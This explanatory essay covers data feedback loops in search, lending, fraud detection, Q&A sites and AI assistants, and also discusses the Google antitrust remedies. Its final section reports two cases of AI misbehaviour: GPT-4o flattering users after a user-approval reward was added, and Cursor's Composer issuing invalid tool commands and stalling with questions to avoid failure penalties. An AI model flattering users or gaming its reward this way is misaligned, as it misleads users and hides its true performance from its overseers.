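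Without the leader's candidates, users' click rate on suggestions fell by 4.6%. They pressed the search button 5.7% more often, which suggests that many of them bypassed the poorer suggestions. Heavy users reacted more strongly than light ones. Lei and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in the click rate on suggestions lowers the click rate on the top search result by 1.85%, so removing the leader's data lowered clicks on that result by a little under 1%.

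The number of searches did not change significantly in any week for new or returning users. The difference in quality led people to click less, but there was no sign within 16 weeks that it drove them away.

In most experiments of this kind, the company trains one system on both groups' data, so any learning reaches everyone and the experiment would miss a feedback loop. This company updated each group's system using only that group's data. The experiment therefore covers part of the loop, in which suggestions affect clicks and those clicks make later suggestions better or worse. Of the four, it comes closest to covering the whole loop.

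The loss of clicks shrank over time, from 8–9% in the first three weeks to about 4% in the last few. Lei and colleagues think that users who no longer saw the leader's suggestions clicked more on the company's own, and that the extra data improved those suggestions. In support of this, the loss was smaller for queries that people had already searched for more often, and the two groups' suggestions for the same queries grew less alike over the summer. New users showed the same trend as returning ones, so the loss didn't shrink only because people got used to poorer suggestions. The evidence on queries is indirect, because the company didn't randomise how much data each query accumulated.

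Lei and colleagues describe a trade-off for a smaller company that uses the leader's data. The data improve the smaller company's product straight away, but they also draw clicks away from its own suggestions, which slows its learning. This drawback would arise even if the smaller company competed just as hard for customers, unlike the one Hagiu and Wright describe for data sharing.

A compromise might be to show the leader's suggestions lower in the list. In a one-day experiment on 250,281 other users, this reduced the click rate by 3.6%, compared with 6.4% when the company removed them altogether.

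It is unclear how far the trade-off goes. Users without the leader's data were still clicking less after 16 weeks, so the experiment doesn't show that a company ever gains by giving up those data. But a test lasting only a few weeks would have overstated the loss by a factor of about two. The company bought finished suggestions rather than raw search records, so the 4.6% reflects the leader's algorithm as well as its data.

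### Whether better results win users

The theory of departing users assumes that people leave when a model serves them badly. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested how much quality matters alongside habit, inattention and mistaken beliefs. In spring 2024 they recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid survey participants, and used a browser extension to record their desktop searches for about two months. They analyzed data from 1,461 people, of whom 96% used Google at the start and the rest used Bing.

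Allcott and colleagues divided the Google users at random into groups:

| Group | Treatment | Bing's share during the payment period | Bing's share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Unrelated instructions about bookmarks | – | about 1% |
| Active choice | A prompt to choose a default search engine, with help in setting it | – | 2.5% |
| Paid trial | $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for 14 days, then an active choice | 60% | 22% |
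| Changed default | $10 to use Bing for two days, then no further prompts | 73% | about 40% |

When people were only asked to choose a search engine, almost all chose Google. People in the paid-trial group faced the same choice two weeks later, after most of them had used Bing, and many kept it. In the $10 group, a third of those who had switched stayed with Bing. The gap between their ratings of Google and Bing shrank by about a third. In a later survey of people who had stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. They could give both reasons, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate learning from habit.

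Many people had only a weak preference for Google. Paying people $1 to use Bing for two weeks gave Bing 31% of searches, while $10 gave it 64% and $25 gave it 74%. About a quarter of searches stayed with Google even at $25, which suggests that some people strongly prefer it.

The changed-default group kept using Bing more than the paid-trial group, although its members had been required to use Bing for only two days. Nobody reminded them to reconsider. Of those still using Bing at the end, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred it. Using a model fitted to all the groups, Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their default and that switching itself costs less than a cent per two weeks. Learning about Bing raised its value to the typical Chrome user by only 21 cents per two weeks, but this changed many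 people's choice because so many were nearly indifferent.

Bing's users behaved differently. Asking them to actively choose a search engine raised Google's share among them from about 4% to 18%. Paying them to try Google had no further lasting effect, apparently because they already knew what it was like.

One part of the experiment tested the effect of result quality. For half of the Google users with a $10 offer, the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on every page without telling them. The share of searches in which these users clicked the top result fell by 15 percentage points, from about 24%. They also rated Bing's results as less relevant than the other half did. Yet after the trial, their use of Bing was only 3.4 points lower, with a standard error of 2.9. The true effect could be zero or a loss of as much as 9 points.

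This is a surprisingly weak response to a drastic change, and it should make one cautious about steep retention functions. But Allcott and colleagues were paying the participants to put up with bad results for two weeks. The participants were also deciding whether to adopt a second search engine, and people may decide differently about leaving the one they have always used. Search users can also easily reword a failed query, while someone whose dictation software keeps getting their words wrong has fewer ways around the problem.

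The sample was younger, better educated and probably more responsive to small payments than the American public. The results may also not apply to phones, where switching could be harder.

### What Google's data would do for Bing

Allcott and colleagues also estimated how much Bing would gain from Google's search records. Bing gave them logs for 43,991 queries that it had not received in the previous year. They followed each query for another year to see whether people clicked the top result more often as searches accumulated.

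Comparing clicks before and after would mislead, because the people searching also change. Early in a news story, for instance, many searchers want to read about it, while later ones may only want to check a date, which they can see without clicking. Allcott and colleagues therefore counted only the changes in clicks they could attribute to a change in the top result. This method assumes that more data help only by changing which results the engine shows and in what order.

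The click rate rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of searches doubled. If Bing had Google's data as well as its own, its click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. Allcott and colleagues put this estimate into their model of users' choices and compared data sharing with other policies, allowing for how each policy would affect the two engines' data.

| Policy or hypothetical case | Google's share of US desktop search | Gain to users per person per year |
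|---|---|---|
| Present situation | 88.9% | – |
| Google shares its data | 88.9% | $0.01 |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| Bing is the default everywhere | 50.0% | −$72.91 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% | $0.06 |
| Users are attentive and well informed, and switching is free | 75.7% | $5.92 |
| The same, and Google shares its data | 75.6% | $5.94 |

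Data sharing has almost no effect in this model because it improves Bing's results only a little, and most Google users never find out. Even when everyone knows how good each engine is, sharing lowers Google's share by only another 0.1 points.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Reversing the order of Bing's results cut clicks on the top result by 15.3 points and Bing's share among people who had tried it by 3.4 points. If share changes in proportion to clicks, a 1.3-point gain in clicks would raise Bing's share among these people by about 0.3 points, or by about 0.8 points if reversal actually cut share by 9 points, which the data don't rule out.

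Allcott and colleagues call the part about data more speculative than the rest of their study. It extrapolates from new queries to established ones and leaves out how Google might respond. Three of the five authors once worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has advised Google in litigation.

### How rankings shape the clicks they learn from

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how far a search engine can redirect users' clicks by rearranging its results. They recruited 85 people they trusted, who ran a browser extension from September 2023 to January 2024. For each search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide some advertisements or shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for users to notice. After discarding each person's first four days and some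 unusable records, they had 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

Google's first result got 43% of the clicks when it stayed in place, 24% when it was moved down one place, and about 16% when it was moved down two.

The experiment puts a number on *performative power*, the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause by replacing its current algorithm with one of a given set of alternatives. Formally,

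performative power = the maximum over a in A of the average over q of E|z₀(q) − z_a(q)|,

where A is the set of alternatives, q is a search, z₀(q) is its outcome under the current algorithm and z_a(q) is the outcome under alternative a. E stands for the expected value, because the same person might not always click the same thing. Here the outcome is 1 if the user clicks the page that Google ranks first and 0 otherwise.

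The formula uses absolute changes, so gains and losses don't cancel. Suppose a page loses 30 clicks and gains 10 others when the results of 100 searches are rearranged. Its total falls by 20, but 40 outcomes have changed, so performative power is at least 0.4. The drop in a page's total therefore gives only a lower bound on performative power. If the alternatives include moving the first result down two places, the bound for these participants is 0.27.

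The number depends on the alternatives and outcomes considered. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues chose these with the European Commission's Google Shopping case in mind. They also looked at searches for which Google displays a box of shopping offers. On those pages, adding advertisements and the box and moving the first result down one place together reduced clicks on that result by 66%.

Whichever page the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Suppose a search engine swaps its first two results by mistake and is then retrained to rank them by raw clicks. The page now in first place gets more clicks than the one below it, so the engine keeps the mistake. For this reason, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe the rankings they tested as close to performatively stable.

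Relevance still mattered. Google's original first choice got more clicks in the top position than other pages did in that position. An engine that sometimes varies the order and compares the clicks pages get in the same position could therefore detect its mistake.

The reversed pages in Allcott and colleagues' experiment provide similar evidence. Normally, the results that people clicked on Bing had an average rank of 1.6. On reversed pages, people clicked results that Bing had originally ranked about fifth on average. If a page lists ten results, people who cared only about position would have clicked results originally ranked about ninth, and people who cared only about relevance would have stayed near 1.6. The observed average is roughly halfway between these, which suggests that both position and relevance affected clicks.

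Allcott and colleagues compared click rates for the top position only, so the position effect doesn't undermine their estimate of the value of data. The effect would mislead anyone who treated a page's click count as a direct measure of its quality.

The 85 participants were a convenience sample, and the results for Bing come from only about 600 searches. European regulators had reported a similar effect in the United Kingdom when a result dropped two places, which makes the Google figures more credible. The extension changed only what people saw, and Google didn't retrain on a separate set of altered rankings, so the experiment measures how the model affects behaviour but not how that behaviour affects the next model.

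### Is data sharing necessary for competition?

Klein and colleagues conclude that making large search engines share their data is necessary for more competition, but probably not sufficient. Allcott and colleagues expect that sharing would not change Google's market share. The disagreement matters in practice because the EU's Digital Markets Act already gives other search engines the right to request such data from dominant ones.

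The two experiments measured different outcomes. Klein and colleagues had raters judge lists of results, not choose a search engine, so their evidence covers only quality. They infer the effect on competition from the idea that users go where they expect the best results, but better results can't attract people who don't know about them. When Allcott and colleagues tested the idea, they found that most people who hadn't tried Bing underestimated it, while many others weren't paying attention.

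The search engines also differed in how far they trailed Google. On the rarest queries, Cliqz was a full point behind and Bing only 0.24 points. Across all queries, weighted by traffic, the gaps were about 0.75 and 0.18 points. Bing already had most of the benefit it could get from data, so more data would help it less than it would help Cliqz. The learning curve from Bing's logs fits this. Going from one search for a query to 5,000 raises the click rate by an estimated 6.1 points, nearly five times the average gain Bing would get from Google's data.

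Klein and colleagues found that rare queries made up 74% of traffic, whereas Allcott and colleagues found that they made up 39% of Bing's searches. These figures differ more than the underlying behaviour does because the two studies define "rare" differently. Klein and colleagues counted a query as rare if it was in the least popular 95% during one week among the users of one browser and extension. Allcott and colleagues counted a query as rare if people searched for it on Bing fewer than 100 times in a year. Many queries that appear once in a small sample would appear thousands of times on Google in a year. The 74% is a reasonable guide to what a small entrant faces, but it isn't the share of all searches for which a large engine lacks data.

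The measures of quality also differ. Klein and colleagues' ratings can capture improvements that don't make people more likely to click the first result, such as a better third result or an answer visible on the results page. Nobody has converted one measure into the other, so it's unclear how many rating points Bing's extra 1.3 percentage points would correspond to.

These differences explain most but not all of the disagreement. Allcott and colleagues' results count against the claim that data sharing is "necessary" for Bing. In their simulation, letting people try Bing for two weeks before they choose lowers Google's market share by about 15 points without any data sharing. The claim is more plausible for a company like Cliqz, because if users tried an engine that failed on most of their unusual queries, the trial might only confirm their doubts.

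Microsoft added ChatGPT to Bing in February 2023, and Google's global share hardly changed over the following year and a half. Klein and colleagues take this as evidence that a large investment in the algorithm failed to make up for Google's advantage in data. Allcott and colleagues' findings weaken this argument. If most Google users never try Bing, a better algorithm would have little effect on their choice of search engine, whether or not data matter.

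Neither experiment measured how sharing data affects investment. Klein and colleagues predict that sharing would lead rivals to innovate, but they rely on a model of tipping by Jens Prüfer, who is one of them, and Schottmüller. Allcott and colleagues keep the companies' investment fixed, so their forecast could be right about Bing's next few years and still miss a new competitor that enters only because the data are available.

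In their model, feedback through data adds only about 1% to a policy's direct effect on the share of Bing, an established rival. This corresponds to a slope of about 0.01, far below the value of 1 at which a market tips. If users respond to quality as strongly as the experiment's results allow, the slope would be several times larger but still well below 1. A new search engine would start on a much steeper part of the learning curve, but no experiment has yet measured how many of its first users would stay.

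## Evidence from systems in use

Companies, websites and courts keep records for years, long enough for a model to be retrained many times on data from its own users. Nobody designed these records as a test, so most cover one or two steps of the feedback loop well and contain little about the others.

### Loans and fraud checks

A lender that has repayment records only for the borrowers it approved may never correct a mistaken belief about a group it rejects, however often it retrains its model.

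Suppose a lender earns €10 on each loan that is repaid and loses €90 on each default, so it needs a repayment rate above 90%. Among recent immigrants the true rate is 93%. In its first year the lender makes ten loans to them and two borrowers default. The chance of two or more defaults in ten such loans is about 15%. The lender's model now estimates the group's repayment rate at 80%, and the lender stops approving its members. It then gets no new repayment data on the group that could correct the estimate, which can still be 80% ten years later.

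Retraining corrects estimates of a group's repayment rate that are too high, but not ones that are too low. If a group's true repayment rate is 80% but its first ten borrowers all happen to repay, the lender keeps lending to the group, and the defaults soon show up in the data.

The lender can test its model by approving a random sample of the people the model would reject. If their true repayment rate were 93%, 400 such loans would produce about 28 defaults, and the margin of error would be 2.5 percentage points, small enough to show that the rate is above 90%. The test would earn about €1,200. If the rate were 80%, as the model predicted, the test would lose about €4,000. Whether that loss is reasonable depends on how many creditworthy people the lender turns away each year.

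Outside data can also help, such as credit-bureau records of how rejected applicants repaid other lenders. But those applicants got a loan because another lender thought they were safe, perhaps at a different interest rate, so they may not resemble the other rejected applicants. If every lender buys the same credit score, there may be hardly any such loans.

Fraud detection can be worse, because a company may fill in missing outcomes with its own guesses. When a bank blocks an application for an account, it never learns whether the applicant was a fraudster. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, describe it as common practice to label such applications as fraud when training the next model. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its model catches 600 of the frauds and wrongly blocks 5% of the legitimate applications.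 The bank then records 5,950 frauds: the 600 it caught, the 400 it missed, which come to light later, and the 4,950 legitimate applications it blocked. About five out of six applications labeled as fraud in the new training data are therefore mistakes of the old model.

Pombal and colleagues simulated this process on more than 500,000 real applications to a large retail bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They trained the first model on three months of true labels. They then moved forward a month at a time, training each later model on data in which every application blocked by earlier models counted as fraud. At every step they set the cutoff so that the model would wrongly flag 5% of legitimate applicants, as measured by the labels the bank would have had.

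The model wrongly flagged 8% of legitimate applicants in the older age group at the first step and 30% at the fourth, measured by the true labels. In the younger group the rate was 15% at the end. The bank would not have noticed any of this, because its own checks also counted the honest people it blocked as frauds. The gap still tended to widen when each age group had a separate cutoff, a common fairness fix. Discarding old training data seemed to bring the apparent error rate closer to the real one but made the two groups more unequal.

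The applications are real, but the researchers retrained the models only on their own computers. They don't report a parallel series of models trained on true labels, so ordinary drift over the months may explain part of the rise. A real bank would also hear from some of the people it had wrongly blocked. And since nobody learns the truth about a blocked application, the "true" labels presumably have some gaps left by the system the bank was using when it collected them.

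In another test, Pombal and colleagues added two artificial features that revealed fraudsters in one group, then made the features useless, as if the fraudsters had adapted. The models had relied on these features and missed useful patterns in the real ones, so they became less accurate and less fair. The models that had performed best before the change no longer did.

In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that refitting a model once on accepted applicants alone can move it as far as the permitted range allows from the model that complete data would produce. In their example, every applicant would repay. A tenth of the applicants have a feature equal to +1 and the rest have −1. The model's single parameter θ, which can't be negative, sets how strongly the feature counts. Any positive θ leads the lender to reject everyone with −1. The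 accepted borrowers all repay, so refitting pushes θ to its maximum. If that maximum is 3, the model gives the accepted tenth a 95% chance of repaying and the rejected nine tenths a 5% chance.

The example is somewhat contrived because the model has no constant term. Even with complete data, its best forecast would be 50% for everyone. But the example involves no response from the applicants, so selective labels alone can make retraining go wrong.

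Valdrighi and colleagues propose that the lender assume the worst about rejected applicants, within limits. If 80% of borrowers with a credit score just above the cutoff repay, and the chance of repayment changes by at most one percentage point for every ten points of score, an applicant who scores 50 points lower must have a 75% to 85% chance of repaying. The lender fits the model to the recorded outcomes of accepted applicants and to nearly the worst outcome in this range for rejected ones. In a simulated lending market, these ranges narrowed to a width of about eight percentage points, and the model stayed closer to the one fitted to complete data than any alternative did.

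The method relies on a limit on how fast repayment can change with the score, which a lender with a fixed cutoff can't learn from accepted applicants. In one experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated this limit from a small set of randomly accepted applicants, so even this method may need some random approvals.

A lender's records, then, are good evidence of which outcomes its model kept out of the data. They don't show whether a belief about a group is true or false, since either leaves the same gap in the data. Police records have a similar gap where patrols didn't go, as in the urn model described earlier.

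### Search logs and the Google case

Search engines get some feedback on almost every query, so their logs can show how results improve as data accumulate. Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in Learning from Data*, used Yahoo's logs and measured the quality of results by users' clicks. Quality rose as more people searched for the same thing, and it rose faster when Yahoo had longer histories of those people. An engine with longer user histories may therefore learn more from each query than a rival with equally many users.

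This is evidence for the link from data to performance, but it isn't an experiment. People with long histories search often, and they may be better at picking the right result. The mix of people who enter a query can also change as the query becomes popular, a problem that Allcott and colleagues had to correct for in Bing's logs.

In *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker studied changes in how long search engines kept identifiable logs and found little evidence that shorter storage made searches less accurate. This is compatible with stronger findings elsewhere if recent data matter more than old data, because a company could then lose little by deleting its archive and still suffer from having few users today.

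The largest collection of evidence on the whole loop comes from a lawsuit. In 2020 the US government and a group of states sued Google, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. A section of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) deals with "The Importance of Scale", meaning the amount of user data. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) collects the main findings, with page references. It is one side's document, but the figures come from the judge's opinion:

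- Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices.
- Google trained one ranking signal on thirteen months of user data. Microsoft would have needed more than seventeen years to collect as much, a ratio of roughly 16 to 1.
- For a search engine with few users, even a small amount of extra data can bring a meaningful improvement.

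The last finding agrees with the Cliqz and Bing experiments in the previous section.

Mehta described a "feedback loop" in which more data and more queries help Google improve its results and earn more from advertisements. Google can then offer more to Apple, phone makers and browser developers for making it the default search engine, which brings in more queries. In most theoretical models, users move to the better service, but in his account they hardly need to notice which service is better. In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion under contracts that made it the default. About half of US queries came through the places those contracts covered, such as the search bar in Apple's Safari browser. Another 20% came through copies of Chrome that users had downloaded themselves, which also use Google by default.

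Google argues instead, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best experience and earned the partners the most revenue. Both accounts could be true, since Google could have the best results and the highest revenue partly because of the queries that the contracts brought it.

The ruling doesn't divide Google's lead between these causes, because the law didn't require it. For liability, the plaintiffs needed to show conduct that "reasonably appears capable of making a significant contribution" to maintaining a monopoly. On remedies, Google argued that the court had to work out how much of its data and revenue came from the unlawful contracts. Mehta refused, though he accepted that the contracts were not the only reason for Google's dominance. A court can act on such a finding,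 but it doesn't measure how strong the loop is.

Neeva, a search engine founded by a former Google executive, is a similarly hard case to interpret. It raised the money it needed, built its own index and could answer 60% of queries itself, yet it closed within four years of its launch. Mehta attributed this partly to its lack of efficient ways to reach users. It also relied on subscriptions while its rivals were free, which probably hurt it. A shortage of data may have contributed, but the case doesn't separate its effect from those of the other factors.

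### What the court ordered

In 2025 Mehta ordered Google to weaken several links. Google must give qualified competitors some of the data it collects from users and a one-time copy of certain data from its web index. For five years it must also supply them with search results and text advertisements on commercial terms. A competitor can use Google's results for up to 40% of its queries in the first year. The limit then declines to give competitors a reason to build their own systems. AI companies can also qualify if they plan to compete in search.

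He rejected the plaintiffs' request that Google sell Chrome and declined to ban Google from paying for default positions. Google may keep paying as long as its partners can change the default every year and choose different defaults for different browsing modes. He worried that a ban would hurt the companies Google pays, although he acknowledged that continued payments could make the other remedies less effective. The government is appealing this part of the decision.

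The choice affects the loop that Mehta described. Data sharing helps rivals improve their results, but Google can still get most of the queries by paying for defaults. Allcott and colleagues, who expected little from data sharing, recommended nearly the reverse in a ProMarket article. They would ban dominant firms from buying default positions, let people get used to another search engine, and then ask them to choose. They also noted that a choice screen without a trial period had reduced Google's market share in the EU by less than two percentage points.

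So far there is little to observe. In May 2026 Mehta denied Google's request to suspend the sharing requirements during the appeal, because sharing was still months away. *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (MLex, 2026) quotes his finding that nobody yet had "any concrete point of reference" for the harm sharing might do. *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties* (Perlman, 2026) reports that Google can ask again once a competitor is ready to receive data. The *Joint Status Report* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) shows that in August the parties were still negotiating terms for the staff of the technical committee that helps enforce the order, including insurance and limits on their later employment.

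In October, Google complained to the court that the government was demanding measures beyond the original order. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December, Law360 reported in *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The appeal could overturn the sharing requirements before they have much effect.

### Question-and-answer sites after ChatGPT

Programmers used to post many of their problems on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site whose posts have served as training data for AI assistants. Posting fell soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If ChatGPT caused the fall, it reduced a source of its own training data, as in the earlier example of the programmers' forum.

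Simple counts also show that activity dropped. *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms and GPT-3-driven Generative AI* (2024) found between 240,000 and 280,000 new posts a month from September 2021 to January 2023, and at most 180,000 a month from April 2023 to the end of the data. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) compared periods before and after the release and found that the number of answers fell by 22% and the number of questions with an accepted answer fell by 26%. But programmers might have posted less in 2023 anyway, for example because technology companies were hiring fewer of them.

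Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs therefore compared Stack Overflow with four sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two were programming forums, one Russian and one Chinese, chosen because access to ChatGPT was restricted in both countries. The other two were mathematics forums, chosen because ChatGPT was then poor at advanced mathematics. The method, called *difference-in-differences*, treats the change on the comparison sites as what would have happened on Stack Overflow without ChatGPT. For example, if posts fell by 30% on Stack Overflow and by 10% on the other sites, the relative fall would be 22%, because 0.70/0.90 is about 0.78.

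Their preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), estimated the relative fall at 15.6%. The version they published in 2024 covered a longer period and found a 25% fall within six months. Posts about the most widely used programming languages fell the most, according to the summary in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). This would be expected if ChatGPT was responsible, since it was trained on more examples of those languages than of others.

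The comparison can't rule out every cause specific to Stack Overflow. In December 2022 the site banned answers written with ChatGPT, so moderators were deleting some posts and perhaps discouraging others. Events in Russia or China could also have affected the forums there.

Evidence from other sites is mixed, even for a single platform. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared discussion groups where people ask questions that a model could answer directly to control groups on the same platform. Over the first six months, posting rose by about 5% relative to the controls, and the confidence interval excludes any decline larger than 3.4%. An earlier study by Gao and Hahn reported an 8.3% fall in Reddit's advice communities.

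Later months are harder to interpret because many Reddit communities restricted posting in the summer of 2023 to protest new charges for access to the site's data, and the gap between the two kinds of group varied widely after that. Still, the early result suggests that ChatGPT didn't replace public questions everywhere. Perhaps people on Reddit care more about hearing from other people than visitors to Stack Overflow do, many of whom only want their code to work.

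### Fewer posts, harder questions

The effect on training data depends on which posts disappeared. In their 2023 preprint, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that votes per post had stayed fairly stable, and inferred that average quality hadn't changed much. If people had taken only their trivial questions to ChatGPT, the remaining posts should have received better votes.

A longer record does show questions becoming harder. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) used an AI system to classify 54,600 questions from a five-year period, 30 for each day. Basic questions made up an average of 33.5% before generative AI and about 6.7% three years after its release. The code in the questions also became more complex, measured by the number of separate paths a program can take when it runs. This measure doesn't depend on the AI system's judgment, so it makes the classification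 results more credible.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the stable votes. The preprint covered only the first months, and a difficult question isn't always a good one. Votes also depend on how many people remain to cast them.

The shift toward harder questions can't explain the whole decline, though. If the number of harder questions had stayed the same while their share rose from 66.5% to 93.3%, the total would have fallen by only about 29%. By the end of 2025, the number of new questions on Stack Overflow had fallen by far more than that, so people were asking fewer of the harder ones too.

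For a company training an assistant, a hard question with a careful answer may be more useful than another explanation of how to sort a list, which its training data already contains thousands of times. In that sense the remaining data could be better, even though there is less of it. But basic questions about new software are also valuable, because when a programming tool changes, beginners' questions are often the first public sign of what confuses people.

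These studies measure how a model affects a public source of data, but not how much the loss of that data harms later models. Companies can make up for some of the loss with official documentation, paid experts, their users' private conversations, and programs that run code to check whether it works.

### Assistants trained on their users' reactions

In those conversations, users react to the model's output by pressing a thumbs-up button, accepting a suggested line of code, or complaining. Developers can train the next model on this feedback within days or even hours. The main public evidence of what happens then comes from the developers' own accounts, which are candid in places, but outsiders can't check them against the data.

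On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

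An invented example shows how adding user approval to the reward can make training favour flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the company's main measure of quality and gets a thumbs-up from 60% of users who rate it, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and gets a thumbs-up from 75%. If the total reward is the quality score plus w times the approval rate, the honest answer earns the higher reward when w is below about 1.33, and the flattering answer does when w is above that. Collecting a million more ratings would give more precise estimates of the two approval rates but would not fix the problem.

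The model had done well in OpenAI's usual checks. The small number of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company followed the users' judgement and later called that the wrong decision. The comparison test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward. Public complaints and the company's own review, both outside the feedback loop, led to the correction.

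The episode is some evidence that users' reactions affect a model's behaviour, but the update combined several changes, including the use of fresher data and the assistant's memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI thought each might have contributed. The update was also in use for only a few days, too short a time for flattered users to change the data for another round of training.

Cursor, which makes an editor for programmers, repeats the cycle of release and retraining much faster. *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025) describes how the company trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when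 the chance of acceptance is at least one in four. Cursor needed about two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The benefit was that the model interrupted them less often with suggestions they didn't want. The acceptance rate alone would make it look as if the model had become much more helpful at writing code.

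Acceptance is also a selective label, because Cursor can't observe how users would have reacted to suggestions it didn't show. An accepted edit may still be wrong, since the user may find a mistake in it later.

Cursor encountered a more serious version of this problem when it extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through Real-Time RL* (2026), the company reported that it had at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by treating the invalid commands as failures. The model also began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written, and Cursor had to change the reward again.

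A lender's rejected applicants drop out of its data as a side effect of its decisions, whereas Composer's training favoured behaviour that kept bad outcomes out of the data. More feedback from the same users wouldn't have solved this, because it would have been missing the same outcomes. It helped when Cursor began recording a kind of failure it had previously discarded.

These accounts show that a model can change within hours or days in response to its users, but they contain little about whether such changes lead people to join or leave. Cursor didn't report whether better suggestions brought in more programmers, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people would have left ChatGPT, or joined it, if the flattering model had stayed in use.

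### Why records rarely identify a loop

If a search engine has nine times as many users as its rival and gives better results every year for a decade, the reason could be its users' data or better engineers. Even a growing lead is ambiguous, because good engineers can also widen a lead.

A market that has settled down provides even less evidence. In the invented dialect example at the start, the speech service ends up with about 826 users and an error rate of about 17% every round. A service with 826 loyal users who don't care about errors would leave identical records. The first service would collapse if it ever fell to 26 users and the second would keep running, but the company couldn't tell from its records which kind it had.

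Researchers can try to measure each link in the loop separately and multiply the results, but the uncertainties multiply too. Suppose 1% more data reduces errors by 0.1%, and a 1% reduction in errors brings in between 2% and 12% more users. The slope of the whole loop is then between 0.2, where a lead fades, and 1.2, where it grows until one competitor has most of the market.

An outside event that changes one link and leaves the rest alone would be more informative. The Google order may eventually provide something close to that, because rivals would receive data on a known date. But it also loosens the contracts for default positions and lets rivals show Google's results for many of their queries, and either change could raise their market share without any learning. To isolate the value of the data, a researcher would have to look only at queries that a rival still answers with its own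 system. The researcher would then compare queries for which Google's records added many clicks with those for which they added almost none.
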